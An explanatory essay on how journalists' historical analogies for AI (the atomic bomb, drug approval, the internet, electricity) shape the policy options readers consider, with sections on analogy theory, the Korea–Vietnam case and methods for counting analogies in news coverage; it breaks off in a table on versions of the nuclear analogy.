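# How Journalists' Historical Analogies for AI Affect Policy Options

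## What a historical analogy is and how to test one

A historical analogy is an inference that two things from different periods, being alike in one respect, are also alike in another. Journalists who write about artificial intelligence (AI) compare it with the atomic bomb, medicines, the internet and electricity, among other things. Each comparison brings some policy options to mind and leaves others out. A policy option is any course of action a government could take, including doing nothing.

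This news sentence is invented but ordinary: "The company will release its most capable AI model next month." A reporter could rewrite it in four ways without changing the news.

- "The company will release its most capable AI model next month, the latest step in a contest that officials compare to the race for the atomic bomb."
- "The company will release its most capable AI model next month, without the trials that a drug maker must complete before it can sell a new pill."
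- "The company will release its most capable AI model next month, and investors see another web browser, the product that brought the internet into ordinary homes in the 1990s."
- "The company will release its most capable AI model next month, but electricity took decades to change the factory, and AI may be just as slow."

A reader who has just seen AI compared to the bomb will probably think about which government gets there first and whether a treaty with inspectors could restrain the others. The sentence about drug trials makes pre-market approval seem natural, where a regulator must judge the evidence of a product's safety before anyone may sell it. The web browser comparison fits light-touch regulation, which sets few rules in advance and relies on markets, general law and later correction. Electricity is the textbook example of a general purpose technology, one that most of the economy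 uses, that improves over time and that leads to further inventions. The policies that go with it concern training, investment and the safety of particular uses.

The same source can support opposing policies, though. People who want their country to build AI faster cite the atomic bomb, and so do people who want an international agency to restrain everyone. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) built experiments around two opposing lessons from the origins of the Second World War. Some participants read that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 helped bring on the war, and others read that the conciliation of Hitler at Munich in 1938 did. News media had used both lessons in the debate over the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, Versailles to argue for leniency and Munich to argue for firmness. A writer who draws a historical analogy therefore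 chooses both an event and a lesson, but often notices only the choice of event.

### Analogy, metaphor, frame and precedent

The *source* is the past case, and the *target* is the present case the writer wants to explain, here AI. *Mapping* means matching the parts and causal relations of the source to those of the target. In the medicines analogy, the drug maker corresponds to the AI developer, the patient to the user, and the clinical trial to a safety test before release. The drug regulator may have no counterpart. This gap gives the analogy much of its persuasive force, because a reader who has matched the other parts is inclined to think AI should have a regulator too.

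The definition in the opening sentence comes from the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), and *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) still uses it. It is narrower than everyday usage. Calling AI a "black box" is a useful metaphor but not a historical analogy, because it doesn't refer to a past event with an outcome. *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's review of comparisons for AI at the Institute for Law & AI, formally separates analogies from metaphors by their effect, since people use analogies to predict or explain something. It then treats the two together because psychologists find that people process them in similar ways. A metaphor can also become a historical analogy. "AI is the new electricity" is a metaphor on a conference slide, but it becomes a historical analogy when someone concludes from it that offices will need thirty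 years to adapt.

A *frame* is broader than either. It selects and emphasizes some aspects of an issue, and so defines what the problem is, who is responsible for it and what would solve it. An analogy is one way to set a frame, but a reporter can also set one without mentioning the past, for example by calling an AI system a consumer product.

A legal precedent resembles a historical analogy, but it has authority that comes from the court that set it. A court bound by an earlier decision must follow it or explain why the new case differs, whereas a newspaper's comparison binds nobody. Lawyers do use analogies to argue about which rule applies, however, and these can affect who is held liable. For example, Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that other people create. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, published in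 The Regulatory Review, explains that a judge who sees a chatbot as a kind of search engine would probably give its maker that protection, while a judge who sees it as a content provider would hold the maker liable for what it produces.

### How people get from a likeness to a conclusion

Someone who reasons by analogy retrieves a source from memory, maps it onto the target, and infers that the target shares some further feature of the source. Each step can go wrong in a different way.

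People tend to recall analogies that look similar on the surface. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a study in which participants had to argue a point by analogy, using scenarios with the same underlying structure as scenes in popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When a scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film. When only the structure matched, 30% did. Experts are better at recalling purely structural matches in their own field, but officials are often not experts in the history they cite. According to Blair and colleagues, the historian Ernest May concluded in 1973 that policymakers rely on the first comparison that comes to mind without testing its relevance. A journalist on deadline is in much the same position. A scientist who warns the public about his own invention will remind the journalist of J. Robert Oppenheimer,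 who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, whether or not anything about controlling uranium applies to software.

For mapping, the standard account is that of the psychologist Dedre Gentner. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, separates attributes, which describe a single thing, from relations, which connect two or more. YELLOW(sun) is an attribute; REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun) is a relation. To understand the sentence "the atom is like the solar system", a listener matches the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, and then follows three rules:

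1. Discard the attributes. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow.
2. Try to keep the relations. The electron revolves around the nucleus.
3. Among relations, prefer those that belong to a connected system.

Gentner calls the preference for connected systems the systematicity principle, and it explains why people keep some true relations and drop others. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom, because mass belongs to a system with force, distance and motion in which changing one changes the others. Temperature is not part of that system. In symbols, if the source objects b₁ and b₂ correspond to the target objects t₁ and t₂, then a relation R(b₁, b₂) becomes R(t₁, t₂), and a higher-order relation such as CAUSE[R₁, R₂] carries over with the relations it connects. Gentner calls a match in attributes alone mere appearance,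 such as a sunflower's resemblance to the sun, which supports no further inferences.

One can test the medicines analogy by checking whether AI shares the causal system behind drug approval. Drugs and AI models both come from large companies, cost a great deal to develop and can hurt people, but these are mostly attributes. Regulators can use a trial to predict how a drug will affect later patients because the pill in the pharmacy is chemically the same as the pill in the trial, and because doctors prescribe it for roughly the condition that the trial studied. Anyone who uses the analogy to propose pre-market approval for AI needs some version of that relation to hold between a test before release and a model's behavior afterwards.

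Gentner's rules describe how people interpret an analogy based on its form. A tightly connected mapping can still be false, so the encyclopedia calls the products of mapping *candidate* inferences and lists criteria for judging them. The mapping must be consistent, with one counterpart for each part of the source. The inferences must not contradict what is already known about the target. If the reasoner has a goal, the inferences should also be relevant to it.

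Facts about the target are hardest to check when the inference is about the future, as it nearly always is in policy. Ghilani and colleagues describe the pattern: situation X led to outcome Y; today's X′ resembles X; therefore X′ will lead to Y′. Because Y′ has not happened yet, we can only check whether the causes that linked X to Y are present again. Even a failed check has some value, since lining up two cases tends to make their differences stand out. For example, a regulator who compares an AI model with a pill will soon notice that developers can change the model after its release.

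### What officials use analogies for

Khong studied the decisions of 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and committed large ground forces to the South. Officials repeatedly referred to the Korean War of 1950–53. Khong argued that an analogy helps a decision-maker with six tasks. The first three diagnose the problem and propose a response, and the other three evaluate that response against the alternatives.

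| Task | Answer that officials could draw from Korea |
|---|---|
| Define the situation | A communist North is attacking a non-communist South, with great powers behind it |
| Judge the stakes | Very high, because unchecked aggression spreads |
| Find a prescription | Intervene with force |
| Estimate the chance of success | Good, since force had preserved South Korea |
| Judge whether it is right | Yes, as help to the victim of an attack |
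| Identify the risks | China may enter the war, as it did in 1950 |

Much of Khong's argument depends on the comparison in the risk row. An official who thought only of Munich had reason to strike hard and at once, while one who remembered Chinese troops entering Korea had reason to intervene but escalate gradually. Johnson did roughly the latter. If Khong is right, the Korean analogy helps explain both why Johnson intervened and why he chose that form of intervention.

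Leaders who cite a historical precedent may have decided on other grounds and found the precedent afterwards. Ghilani and colleagues interpret the case studies as showing that leaders use analogies to justify decisions, but that analogies also help them decide in uncertain situations. A senator who mentions the atomic bomb at an AI hearing may likewise be justifying a position already held.

Korea had itself once been the target of an analogy. Asking Congress in July 1950 to support the defense of South Korea, President Harry Truman invoked "the fateful lesson of the 1930's", meaning that appeasement leads to war. When Korea later became the source for Vietnam, the comparison still implied the stakes of the 1930s. According to The New York Review of Books, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, count Truman's decision among their examples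 of history badly used, even though most people now applaud it. They were judging his reasoning, and a good result does not show that anyone tested the analogy, since a writer's comparison can turn out well by luck.

### Testing an analogy: Korea and Vietnam

Neustadt and May's *Thinking in Time* (1986) sets out a procedure for staff who face a decision and have little time. Donato (2024) summarizes it in *A Framework for Foresight*. Before anyone debates what to do, the staff sort their information into what is known, unclear and presumed. When an analogy comes up, they list its similarities to the present case and its differences from it. May's rule of thumb was that a list with fewer than three of each calls for more discussion. The staff then ask what new evidence would change a presumption. This is called "Alexander's question," after a doctor who put it to his colleagues in 1976, when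 the US government was deciding whether to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.

Likenesses between Vietnam in 1965 and Korea are easy to list. Both countries had a communist North that supported war in the South, a South that depended on the United States, and a border with China.

George Ball, the under secretary of state and the chief dissenter in Johnson's administration, had already argued in a long memorandum of October 1964 that South Vietnam differed from Korea. The United States had fought in Korea under a United Nations mandate, but in Vietnam it had only the request of the government in Saigon. Other nations had sent substantial forces to Korea. The South Korean government of 1950 was stable, while Saigon was in political chaos. The Koreans were fresh when their war began, while the Vietnamese had been fighting for almost twenty years. The Korean War had begun with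 a massive invasion across a recognized border, while South Vietnam faced slow infiltration and a rebellion.

That makes three likenesses and five differences, so the Korea analogy passes May's count. The count only guards against haste. Someone still has to weigh what is on the list, and Gentner's distinction helps with that. Force worked in Korea, to the extent that it did, because an army had crossed a line, a stronger army could push it back, and the government behind the line could then hold its territory. Without the invading army and the stable government, two of those conditions are missing. The shared border with China is a likeness with a real causal role, and it is a reason for caution. The hostility to communism shared by Washington's two clients had almost nothing to do with why force worked.

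*From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (American Diplomacy, 2011), an essay that defends the official view of Korea, argues that major communist powers directed the Korean conflict, to the point of eclipsing the aims of local communists, while the war in Vietnam had indigenous roots. Historians have long disputed how far Korea was a civil war. But if the essay is right, American officials drew an accurate lesson from Korea and were still wrong to apply it to Vietnam, which shows that people can understand the source of an analogy well and still map it badly onto a new case.

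Officials sorting the facts in 1965 could have listed as *known* that governments in Saigon had fallen one after another since the coup of November 1963, and that France had lost its own war in Vietnam in 1954. What would bring China into the war was *unclear*. Ball wrote in his *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* that there was a threshold somewhere, that nobody knew where "even within wide margins of error", and that the United States had misjudged it in Korea. Officials *presumed* that North Vietnam controlled the rebellion tightly enough to stop it, and that bombing could make it do so. Alexander's question matters most for that presumption. Evidence that the rebels were recruiting mostly in the South, and kept recruiting under the bombing, should have changed officials' minds.

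Ball drew the conclusion himself. Time's *Pentagon Papers* quotes his memorandum of July 1, 1965, which warned that once American troops were fighting in large numbers, the United States would be at war with much of the South Vietnamese people. In 1961 Kennedy had called him crazy for predicting that 300,000 American soldiers would be in South Vietnam within five years, and by the end of 1966 about 385,000 were there.

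The analogy also affected which options stood out. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on Ball's memorandum of October 1964 lists his four options: continue as before, take over the war, mount an air offensive against the North, or work for a political settlement. William Bundy, another senior official at the State Department, answered with a 42-page paper and five options. Three of the five involved negotiation, but only combined with continuing the present programs, so settlement was no longer a separate option. Nobody can show that the Korea analogy was the reason, but anyone who saw the conflict as an invasion had little cause to list a settlement with the invader separately.

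Ball's critique also shows a limit of the method, since he had competently tested the analogy in writing before the main decisions, and Johnson still escalated. Donato's example of success is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Kennedy wanted such scrutiny. His advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped to turn him against the strike, and they dropped weaker parallels with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade. Donato concedes that it would be simplistic to credit good history with defusing the crisis. A single admired case, which Neustadt and May picked out afterwards, also cannot show how often the procedure improves decisions. The procedure does reliably put the presumptions on paper, where an editor or a committee chair can see them.

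### Fifty-five comparisons for AI

Scholars have drawn most of their material on historical analogies from war and peace. Maas's survey, the widest for AI, catalogues 55 comparisons and what each emphasizes to policymakers. He sorts them into five groups: what AI is (a brain, a product, an alien), how it works (an optimization process, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a legal person), how they use it (a judge, a weapon, the new electricity), and what unintended effects it has (a pollutant, a cause of catastrophe).

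Most of the 55 are not historical analogies in the strict sense, because they name no past case. Two of the four families in the rewritten news sentence have clear entries. Maas lists nuclear weapons under "critical strategic asset", which emphasizes geopolitics, races between states and proliferation. Maas lists electricity with fire and the internal combustion engine as a "generally enabling technology", which emphasizes use across sectors, industrial effects and inequality. Medicines have no entry of their own, and the closest is AI as a product, which suggests product safety rules. Maas warns that this model can miss risks that arise during development and harms to fundamental rights that do not look like consumer harms. The internet appears in the review mainly as an earlier technology that people fought over using metaphors. The US military's description of it as "cyberspace", a domain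 like land or sea, supported the creation of a military Cyber Command.

Maas also distinguishes five stages at which a comparison can affect policy. This distinction is useful because people who say that "metaphors matter" often mean only one of the stages.

- *Innovation.* Describing the electric car as a "computer on wheels" helped to keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1.
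- *Research on impacts.* The words for a technology affect which academic fields take it up and which harms they look for.
- *The agenda.* Vivid descriptions of injuries helped campaigners to win bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines. The same approach has worked less well against "killer robots".
- *Policymaking.* Early debates about nanotechnology borrowed heavily from asbestos and from genetically modified crops.
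- *Legislation and courts.* Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the systems collage tools, which implies copying. Their opponents prefer the image of an art inspector who takes measurements, which implies fair use or no copyright issue at all.

These illustrations from other scholars' case studies show that influence at each stage is plausible, but they do not measure how large it is. Maas acknowledges this in places, and points out that even among people who read about crime described as a "virus", most still chose law-and-order policies.

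Maas holds that a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems fair for "black box", but it is too generous for historical analogies. A writer who says that AI will spread slowly *because* electricity did has made a causal claim and a forecast, and either can be false. Maas's questions for testing a comparison are still good: what features it emphasizes, whether it captures them well, what it hides, what other comparison would fit the same features, and what follows for regulation.

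### The five policy questions and the path to a law

A legislative aide most needs an answer to Maas's last question, about regulation, but that question is too broad to answer as a whole. It can be divided into five narrower questions: what is regulated, when, by whom, with what instrument, and what the analogy leaves out. The table gives the usual answers for the four families, before any test of whether those answers suit AI.

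| Analogy | What is regulated | At what moment | By whom | With what instrument | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Scarce materials and the sites that use them | Before anyone builds | Security agencies, international inspectors | Licenses, export controls, treaties, or a state program to build first | Everyday commercial uses and their harms |
| Medicines | Each product | Before sale | An expert regulator | Pre-market approval | Risks during development; products with thousands of uses |
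| Internet | The conduct of users and firms | After harm appears | Courts and general agencies | Light-touch regulation | Harms that later correction cannot undo |
| Electricity | Suppliers, equipment and particular uses | As the technology spreads | Sector regulators and standards bodies | Technical standards, utility rules, public investment | Dangers that come from the most capable systems themselves |

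If a columnist compares AI with the bomb but cannot fill in the cell for the scarce material, the comparison conveys alarm and no policy. Filling in the cells also exposes disagreements that a shared analogy can hide. For example, two senators might both cite nuclear weapons when one wants inspectors and the other wants a state laboratory.

An analogy's soundness does not show whether it has any effect, since even a poor analogy may change votes. For an analogy in a news story to change the law through public opinion, it has to influence readers, their views have to get a lawmaker's attention, that attention has to lead to a bill, and the bill has to become law. Each step needs its own kind of evidence. Lawmakers and their staff also read the news, so an analogy can reach them directly.

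Researchers study the link between story and reader mostly with *survey experiments*, in which they show different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. The results so far range from an average effect near zero in Ghilani and colleagues' studies to 7.4 percentage points in Blair and colleagues' studies, and both teams worked on foreign policy. The link to lawmakers is a matter of *agenda-setting*, which is influence on the issues they attend to rather than on what they decide. Researchers can test this link with a *field experiment*, in which they randomize something people encounter in their ordinary setting, such as the email a legislator receives. They can't infer from a change in a reader's opinion that a committee has noticed, or from a hearing that a bill will follow.

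Scholars can rarely run randomized experiments on bills and laws, so they use *process tracing*, which means testing a causal claim about one case by looking for the evidence that each rival explanation would leave behind. If a newspaper's comparison with drug approval led to a licensing clause, the comparison should appear in memos or testimony before the clause appears in a draft. If the clause came from an industry group or an older bill, it should predate the coverage. The wording also matters, because a comparison written into a legal definition can remain there after the facts behind it have changed. Maas's example is the American export controls of the 1990s, whose thresholds for "high-performance computers" didn't account for how quickly the technology was changing.

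## Counting the analogies in AI coverage

People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can recall examples, and one comparison with Hiroshima is easier to recall than ten with the power grid. An editor who wants to know which analogy dominates AI coverage therefore has to count the analogies. Researchers do this with content analysis, which turns texts into data by applying the same written rules to each one. For analogies, that means choosing the outlets, building a word list, hand-coding a sample, correcting the count, and recording who made each comparison.

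### Outlets and words

The choice of outlets should depend on the question. Researchers studying what voters read need news sites with large audiences, while those interested in lawmakers should also include the political newsletters that lawmakers' staff read. Many databases mix press releases with news stories, but researchers should count press releases separately because companies write them. They should also report each analogy's share of all AI stories rather than raw counts, because AI coverage has grown so much that almost any analogy will seem to be on the rise.

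A word list then picks out candidates. This works much better for some of the four families than for others.

| Analogy | Words to look for in AI stories | Stories that match but compare nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb | atomic bomb, Manhattan Project, Oppenheimer, Hiroshima, nonproliferation | Nuclear plants that power data centers; AI in nuclear command |
| Medicines | drug approval, clinical trial, Food and Drug Administration | AI that discovers drugs or reads scans |
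| Internet | dot-com, web browser, early internet, Section 230 | Almost any story about an online company |
| Electricity | new electricity, electrification, Edison, power grid | Data centers' demand for power; household bills |

Anyone who ranked the families by raw matches would mostly be measuring how noisy the four lists are.

### Deciding what is a comparison

*How historical analogies in newspapers of five countries make sense* (Axelrod and Forster, 2017) is the best model for the hand-coding. Axelrod and Forster studied coverage of two terrorist attacks and an uprising. They counted a reference to an earlier situation as an analogy if it was relevant to the current one because of a similarity or contrast. They left out events used only as dates or background, such as "since the creation of NATO", and coded myths, novels and films separately. Under these rules, dating computing to the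 years of the Manhattan Project would not count as a historical analogy, and neither would mentioning the Terminator.

Axelrod and Forster used human coders because the software of the time counted words with almost no context. A count of "Afghanistan" would have mixed references to the country where Osama bin Laden was living with warnings drawn from the Soviet Union's failure there. Language models can now use that context to do much of the sorting, but someone still has to code a sample by hand to find out how often the model is wrong.

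Two people should code the same stories separately. When analogies are rare, a simple percentage of agreement makes coders look better than they are. Suppose that each coder finds an analogy in 10 percent of paragraphs and that they agree on 95 percent of paragraphs. Two people marking paragraphs at random at that rate would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

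κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.72.

Axelrod and Forster's coders had an agreement score of 0.91 on whether a paragraph contained a historical analogy. Axelrod and Forster cite a convention that treats any score above 0.75 as excellent, so people can identify historical analogies reliably if the rules are clear.

The coders should also note whether the writer accepts the comparison. In the newspapers Axelrod and Forster studied, 14 percent of the analogies were denials that a past event resembled the present one. Often nobody had claimed that it did. A columnist who writes that AI is nothing like the atomic bomb still makes readers think of the bomb, but it would be odd to count the column as support for the analogy. Coders also need to record the lesson the writer draws, since the same analogy can support opposing policies.

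### Correcting the count

In an invented example, researchers collect 10,000 stories about AI, and their word list flags 400 of them for nuclear terms. They read a random sample of the flagged stories and find that 55 percent compare AI with nuclear weapons, while the others concern power plants for data centers or the use of AI in nuclear command. They also read a random sample of the 9,600 unflagged stories and find that 1 percent contain a nuclear comparison in words missing from the list.

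- Real comparisons among the flagged stories: 400 × 0.55 = 220
- Comparisons that the list missed: 9,600 × 0.01 = 96
- Corrected count: 220 + 96 = 316

In general, if N is the number of stories, F the number flagged, p the share of flagged stories that are real comparisons and m the share of unflagged stories that the list missed, the corrected count is

T = F·p + (N − F)·m.

The correction can change how the families rank as well as their size. Suppose the electricity list flagged 300 of the same stories, 80 percent of those were real matches, and the miss rate was again 1 percent. Electricity would then total 240 + 97 = 337, ahead of the bomb, even though its list flagged a hundred fewer stories.

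Errors in m matter most because m is multiplied by the large number of unflagged stories. If the researchers read 300 unflagged stories and found three comparisons, their estimate would be 1 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent. That range corresponds to 20 to 280 missed stories, so the corrected count could be as low as 240 or as high as 500, even with p known exactly. It is usually better to spend more reading time on the unflagged stories than on the flagged ones, although most people would rather read the flagged ones because they are more interesting.

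### The largest count

The biggest published count is *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The researchers searched 7.9 million articles that 325 US sources published between 2012 and 2020. Of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, 3,207 used at least one of four frames. "Competition" presents AI as a race between countries or companies, "World Without Work" as machines replacing human labor, "Economic Gold Rush" as a source of enormous wealth, and "Killer Robots" as weapons that choose their own targets.

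| Frame | Articles, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share | From three press-release services | From The New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1.3% | 2015 | 509 (30%) | 105 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 0.5% | 2015 | 78 (11%) | 79 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 0.6% | 2018 | 301 (45%) | 7 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 0.2% | 2015 | 36 (8%) | 121 |

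The column for press-release services combines the study's figures for PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which together supplied about 43 percent of all the AI articles in the collection and nearly half of the Gold Rush ones. The order is quite different in The New York Times, where Killer Robots comes first and Gold Rush is almost absent. The database did not include The Wall Street Journal or The Washington Post. The overall finding that Competition dominates therefore describes a mixture of journalism and corporate publicity, and anyone interested in newspapers would do better to look at them separately.

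Imbrie and colleagues read 250 articles that their word lists had not flagged and found that six used one of the frames. At that rate, 2.4 percent, about 2,900 of the roughly 122,000 unflagged articles would use one, nearly as many as the search found. With a sample of 250, the plausible range is roughly 1,100 to 6,300. Six articles are also far too few to show which frames the lists missed most often.

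None of the four frames is a historical analogy, so using them as stand-ins takes some care. The search for Competition looked for terms such as "Sputnik" and "arms race" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, but also for "battle" and "rivalry". These articles mentioned Google more often than any other organization. A story about two companies fighting over the same engineers would count, even though it has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Gold Rush articles often liken AI to electricity, according to the study, but the search used phrases like "AI revolution" and "golden opportunity", so it could easily miss a sober column on how slowly factories electrified.

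### What the newspaper studies counted

Smaller studies have examined newspapers more closely. In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) found 2,485 articles that mentioned AI in five US newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. They drew a random sample of 399, in proportion to the number of articles from each paper and year. Business and the economy was the main topic in 35 percent of articles. About 53 percent mentioned some benefit of AI and 48 percent some risk, and the share that discussed ethics rose from 8 percent in 2017 to 27 percent in 2018. Well over half of the articles came from the New York Times, so the results reflect its coverage more than that of the American press as a whole.

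Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, read 1,039 articles on AI and automation from The New York Times and The Washington Post, starting further back, in 1985. They drew ten frames from the articles themselves, ranging from "Gate to heaven" to "Frankenstein's monster". The "Kasparov syndrome" frame is named after the chess champion who lost to a computer in 1997, but it covers any fear that machines will outclass people. Even this frame's frequency therefore does not show how often the articles mention the match.

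Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The coverage was more measured than its reputation suggests. Benefits outweighed costs in 46 percent of articles and costs outweighed benefits in 37 percent, but most articles used neither the language of hype nor that of disappointment. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Some compared AI to electricity or fire, which the study cites as typical examples of hype without reporting how many such comparisons there were.

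Only one study in this group singles out nuclear weapons. João Magalhães and Rik Smit, of the universities of Manchester and Groningen, analyzed The New York Times, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the arrival of ChatGPT. *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their article, says comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or with climate impacts were a common theme in all three newspapers. The summary gives no count, so "common theme" could mean a dozen articles or several hundred.

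No published study seems to have counted the bomb, medicines, internet and electricity analogies side by side. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of dozens of recent studies updated in 2026, lists no such study. Most of the studies it covers are about metaphors that don't refer to past events, such as parrots, mirrors and assistants. A newsroom or a graduate student could do the count in a few weeks with the method above.

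### A rough ranking, period by period

Without that count, the four families can only be ranked by proxy, and the result is patchy.

From 2012 to 2015, comparisons with war and weapons were probably the most common analogies. Competition and Killer Robots were almost equally common in CSET's collection in 2015, and both reached their highest share of AI articles that year. An unknown share of this coverage was about the atomic bomb.

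From 2016 to 2020, Competition stayed in first place and Gold Rush rose to second. Electricity therefore probably became more common too, though mostly in press releases and the business press.

From mid-2021 to mid-2022, AI stories in the three big American dailies were mostly about products that worked or failed. They rarely made grand comparisons of any kind, so ranking the families of analogies for that year would be guesswork.

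Based on the three-country study, the bomb is the best candidate for the most common analogy from late 2022 to 2023. But that study began more than two years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and its summary doesn't show how much of the nuclear theme came after the release.

For 2024 to late 2026, the only evidence is scholars' impressions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the nuclear analogy as particularly prevalent in academic, policy and public discussion. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* lists "nuclear bomb" among the early warnings, calls it "dramatic but vague", and finds that more specific criticisms had become prominent by 2025. But its 2024 list came from public discussion and its 2025 list from academic papers, so some of the change may reflect the different sources. The same author's survey of studies notes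 that the phrase "AI bubble" is widely used but that nobody has studied it at length. Many people who use it presumably have the dot-com crash in mind, which would make it a form of the internet analogy.

The most common analogy since 2023 has therefore most likely been the bomb, though confidence in this is low. Before that, electricity was probably its main rival among peaceful technologies. The internet and medicines can't be ranked. They don't appear in the published results, but this is only weak evidence that they are rare, because no researcher made a category for them and both are hard to find with a word list.

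### Why a particular past comes to mind

Axelrod and Forster's results help explain why some sources are so popular. They read the first week's coverage of the September 11 attacks of 2001, the Mumbai attacks of 2008 and the Tahrir Square protests of 2011, in leading newspapers from the United States, Israel, Lebanon, India and China. They found 881 historical analogies in 1,061 articles.

Similarity strongly affected which past events writers chose as analogies. In coverage of the Mumbai attacks, 76 percent of the analogies were to earlier terrorist attacks, and about the same share in coverage of the Tahrir Square protests were to earlier popular unrest. No article likened the Egyptian protests to a terrorist attack. Writers also preferred events from the region where the news was happening.

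Salience, or how readily a past event comes to mind regardless of the news, had an independent effect. Each newspaper drew more on its own region's history than the other papers did, wherever the news came from. Salience can also outweigh similarity. The 1993 World Trade Center bombing was the closest match for September 11, with the same target, the same kind of attacker and the same aim, but the five newspapers mentioned it 16 times, compared with 52 mentions of Pearl Harbor and its aftermath.

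Axelrod and Forster attribute this to the writers' purpose. Unlike advisers who have to predict a policy's results, journalists often seem to start with a point and then look for an event that illustrates it, so one shared feature is enough. After September 11, writers used Pearl Harbor to convey shock and scale. Another writer used a recent panic about sharks in Florida to illustrate how the media inflate a crisis. Most references took up only a sentence or two, which left no room for the causal check that Gentner's account of mapping requires.

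This fits AI coverage fairly well. The atomic bomb is a poor causal match for a chatbot, but it quickly conveys danger and scientists' remorse, and Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* reminded a huge audience of it in July 2023. Its appearance in Dutch and Brazilian newspapers suggests that it is salient far outside the United States. September 11, the most novel of the three events, also drew the widest range of analogies, so analogies for AI might vary widely too. However, the AI story has unfolded slowly, with no clear first day, and nobody has repeated the study on a technology.

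Even an excellent hand-coder will miss analogies that reporters have in mind but never write down. Edy and Daradanova (2006), in *Reporting through the lens of the past*, looked for these in coverage of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003. Seventeen years earlier, the shuttle Challenger had exploded after managers overrode engineers' warnings about launching in the cold. The researchers took the "lessons" of Challenger from a space reporter's 1987 book. Then, in transcripts of seven briefings that NASA, the US space agency, gave in the five days after the Columbia accident, they counted every question that applied one of those lessons, whether or not it named Challenger.

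Nearly a quarter of the questions did. On the first day only six of 47 did, and those were rather general. By the middle of the following week such questions were more frequent and much sharper, while open references to Challenger had become less common. One reporter asked whether managers had heard a "sugar coated" version of engineers' alarm about debris hitting the wing. The printed stories then focused more on NASA's organizational failings than on the mechanical cause, often without mentioning Challenger.

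A reporter might ask about ignored warnings after any disaster, so a quarter may be too high. But Edy and Daradanova interviewed two of the reporters, and both brought up Challenger before anyone asked about it. Similarly, a reporter who asks an AI company which outside experts tested its model before release may be thinking of drug trials, but a search for the medicines analogy would find nothing in the finished story.

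Edy and Daradanova also see a benefit in such memories. Reporters depend on officials for most of their facts, and a shared memory gives them grounds to doubt the official version. But if the old story fits badly, reporters may ask the wrong questions.

### Who supplies the comparison

Many of the analogies in news stories come from quoted sources. Business people are the most frequent sources in AI coverage. Chuan and colleagues found that 65 percent of articles cited them, while 29 percent cited scientists. Of the 208 articles from 2021–22 that Vicsek and colleagues coded, 155 cited someone from a company, 35 a politician or government source, and eight an activist. According to *AI hype in journalism*, stories about automation used to rely on government officials and administrators, but reporters turned to technology executives once "AI" became the usual label.

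An article's tone is related to its choice of sources. Vicsek and colleagues found that 71 percent of articles citing only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion stressed benefits, compared with 12 percent of articles citing no such person. They counted university researchers describing their own systems as having a stake. The hype, including comparisons to things like electricity, tended to appear in one or two sentences connected to industry figures with an interest in the product. Tone may also partly determine the choice of sources, since a reporter already planning a positive story about a product will call the people who make it.

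Officials matter more for comparisons with rivalry and war. In CSET's collection, Competition articles mentioned Donald Trump more often than anyone else, and Killer Robots articles mentioned Elon Musk most. These counts cover mentions, not quotations, and nobody has published figures on how many nuclear comparisons come from officials, executives, scientists or reporters. The coding sheet therefore needs one column for the speaker and another for the speaker's interest, because "AI is the new electricity" is different evidence coming from an economic historian than from someone raising money.

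About a fifth of the articles that cited only interested parties still stressed downsides, because the journalists added their own criticism. The figure was 38 percent at The New York Times and 7 percent at The Wall Street Journal.

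## The atomic bomb: racing, controlling and licensing

A writer who compares AI with the bomb may have in mind a secret wartime laboratory, treaties, missile silos or power stations. Proposals for AI draw on four versions of the analogy. People who use the race version want their government to build the technology before its rivals do. In the control version, states agree on limits and let inspectors check that they comply. In the deterrence version, each power holds back because another could stop it or retaliate. In the licensing version, which comes from civil nuclear power, a domestic agency would supervise AI developers as nuclear regulators supervise reactor operators.

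| Version | What is regulated | At what moment | By whom | With what instrument | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Little at home; leaks and exports to rivals | At once, before a rival succeeds | Defense and energy departments | Public money, secrecy, fewer rules | Whether the rival is racing; safety work that takes time |
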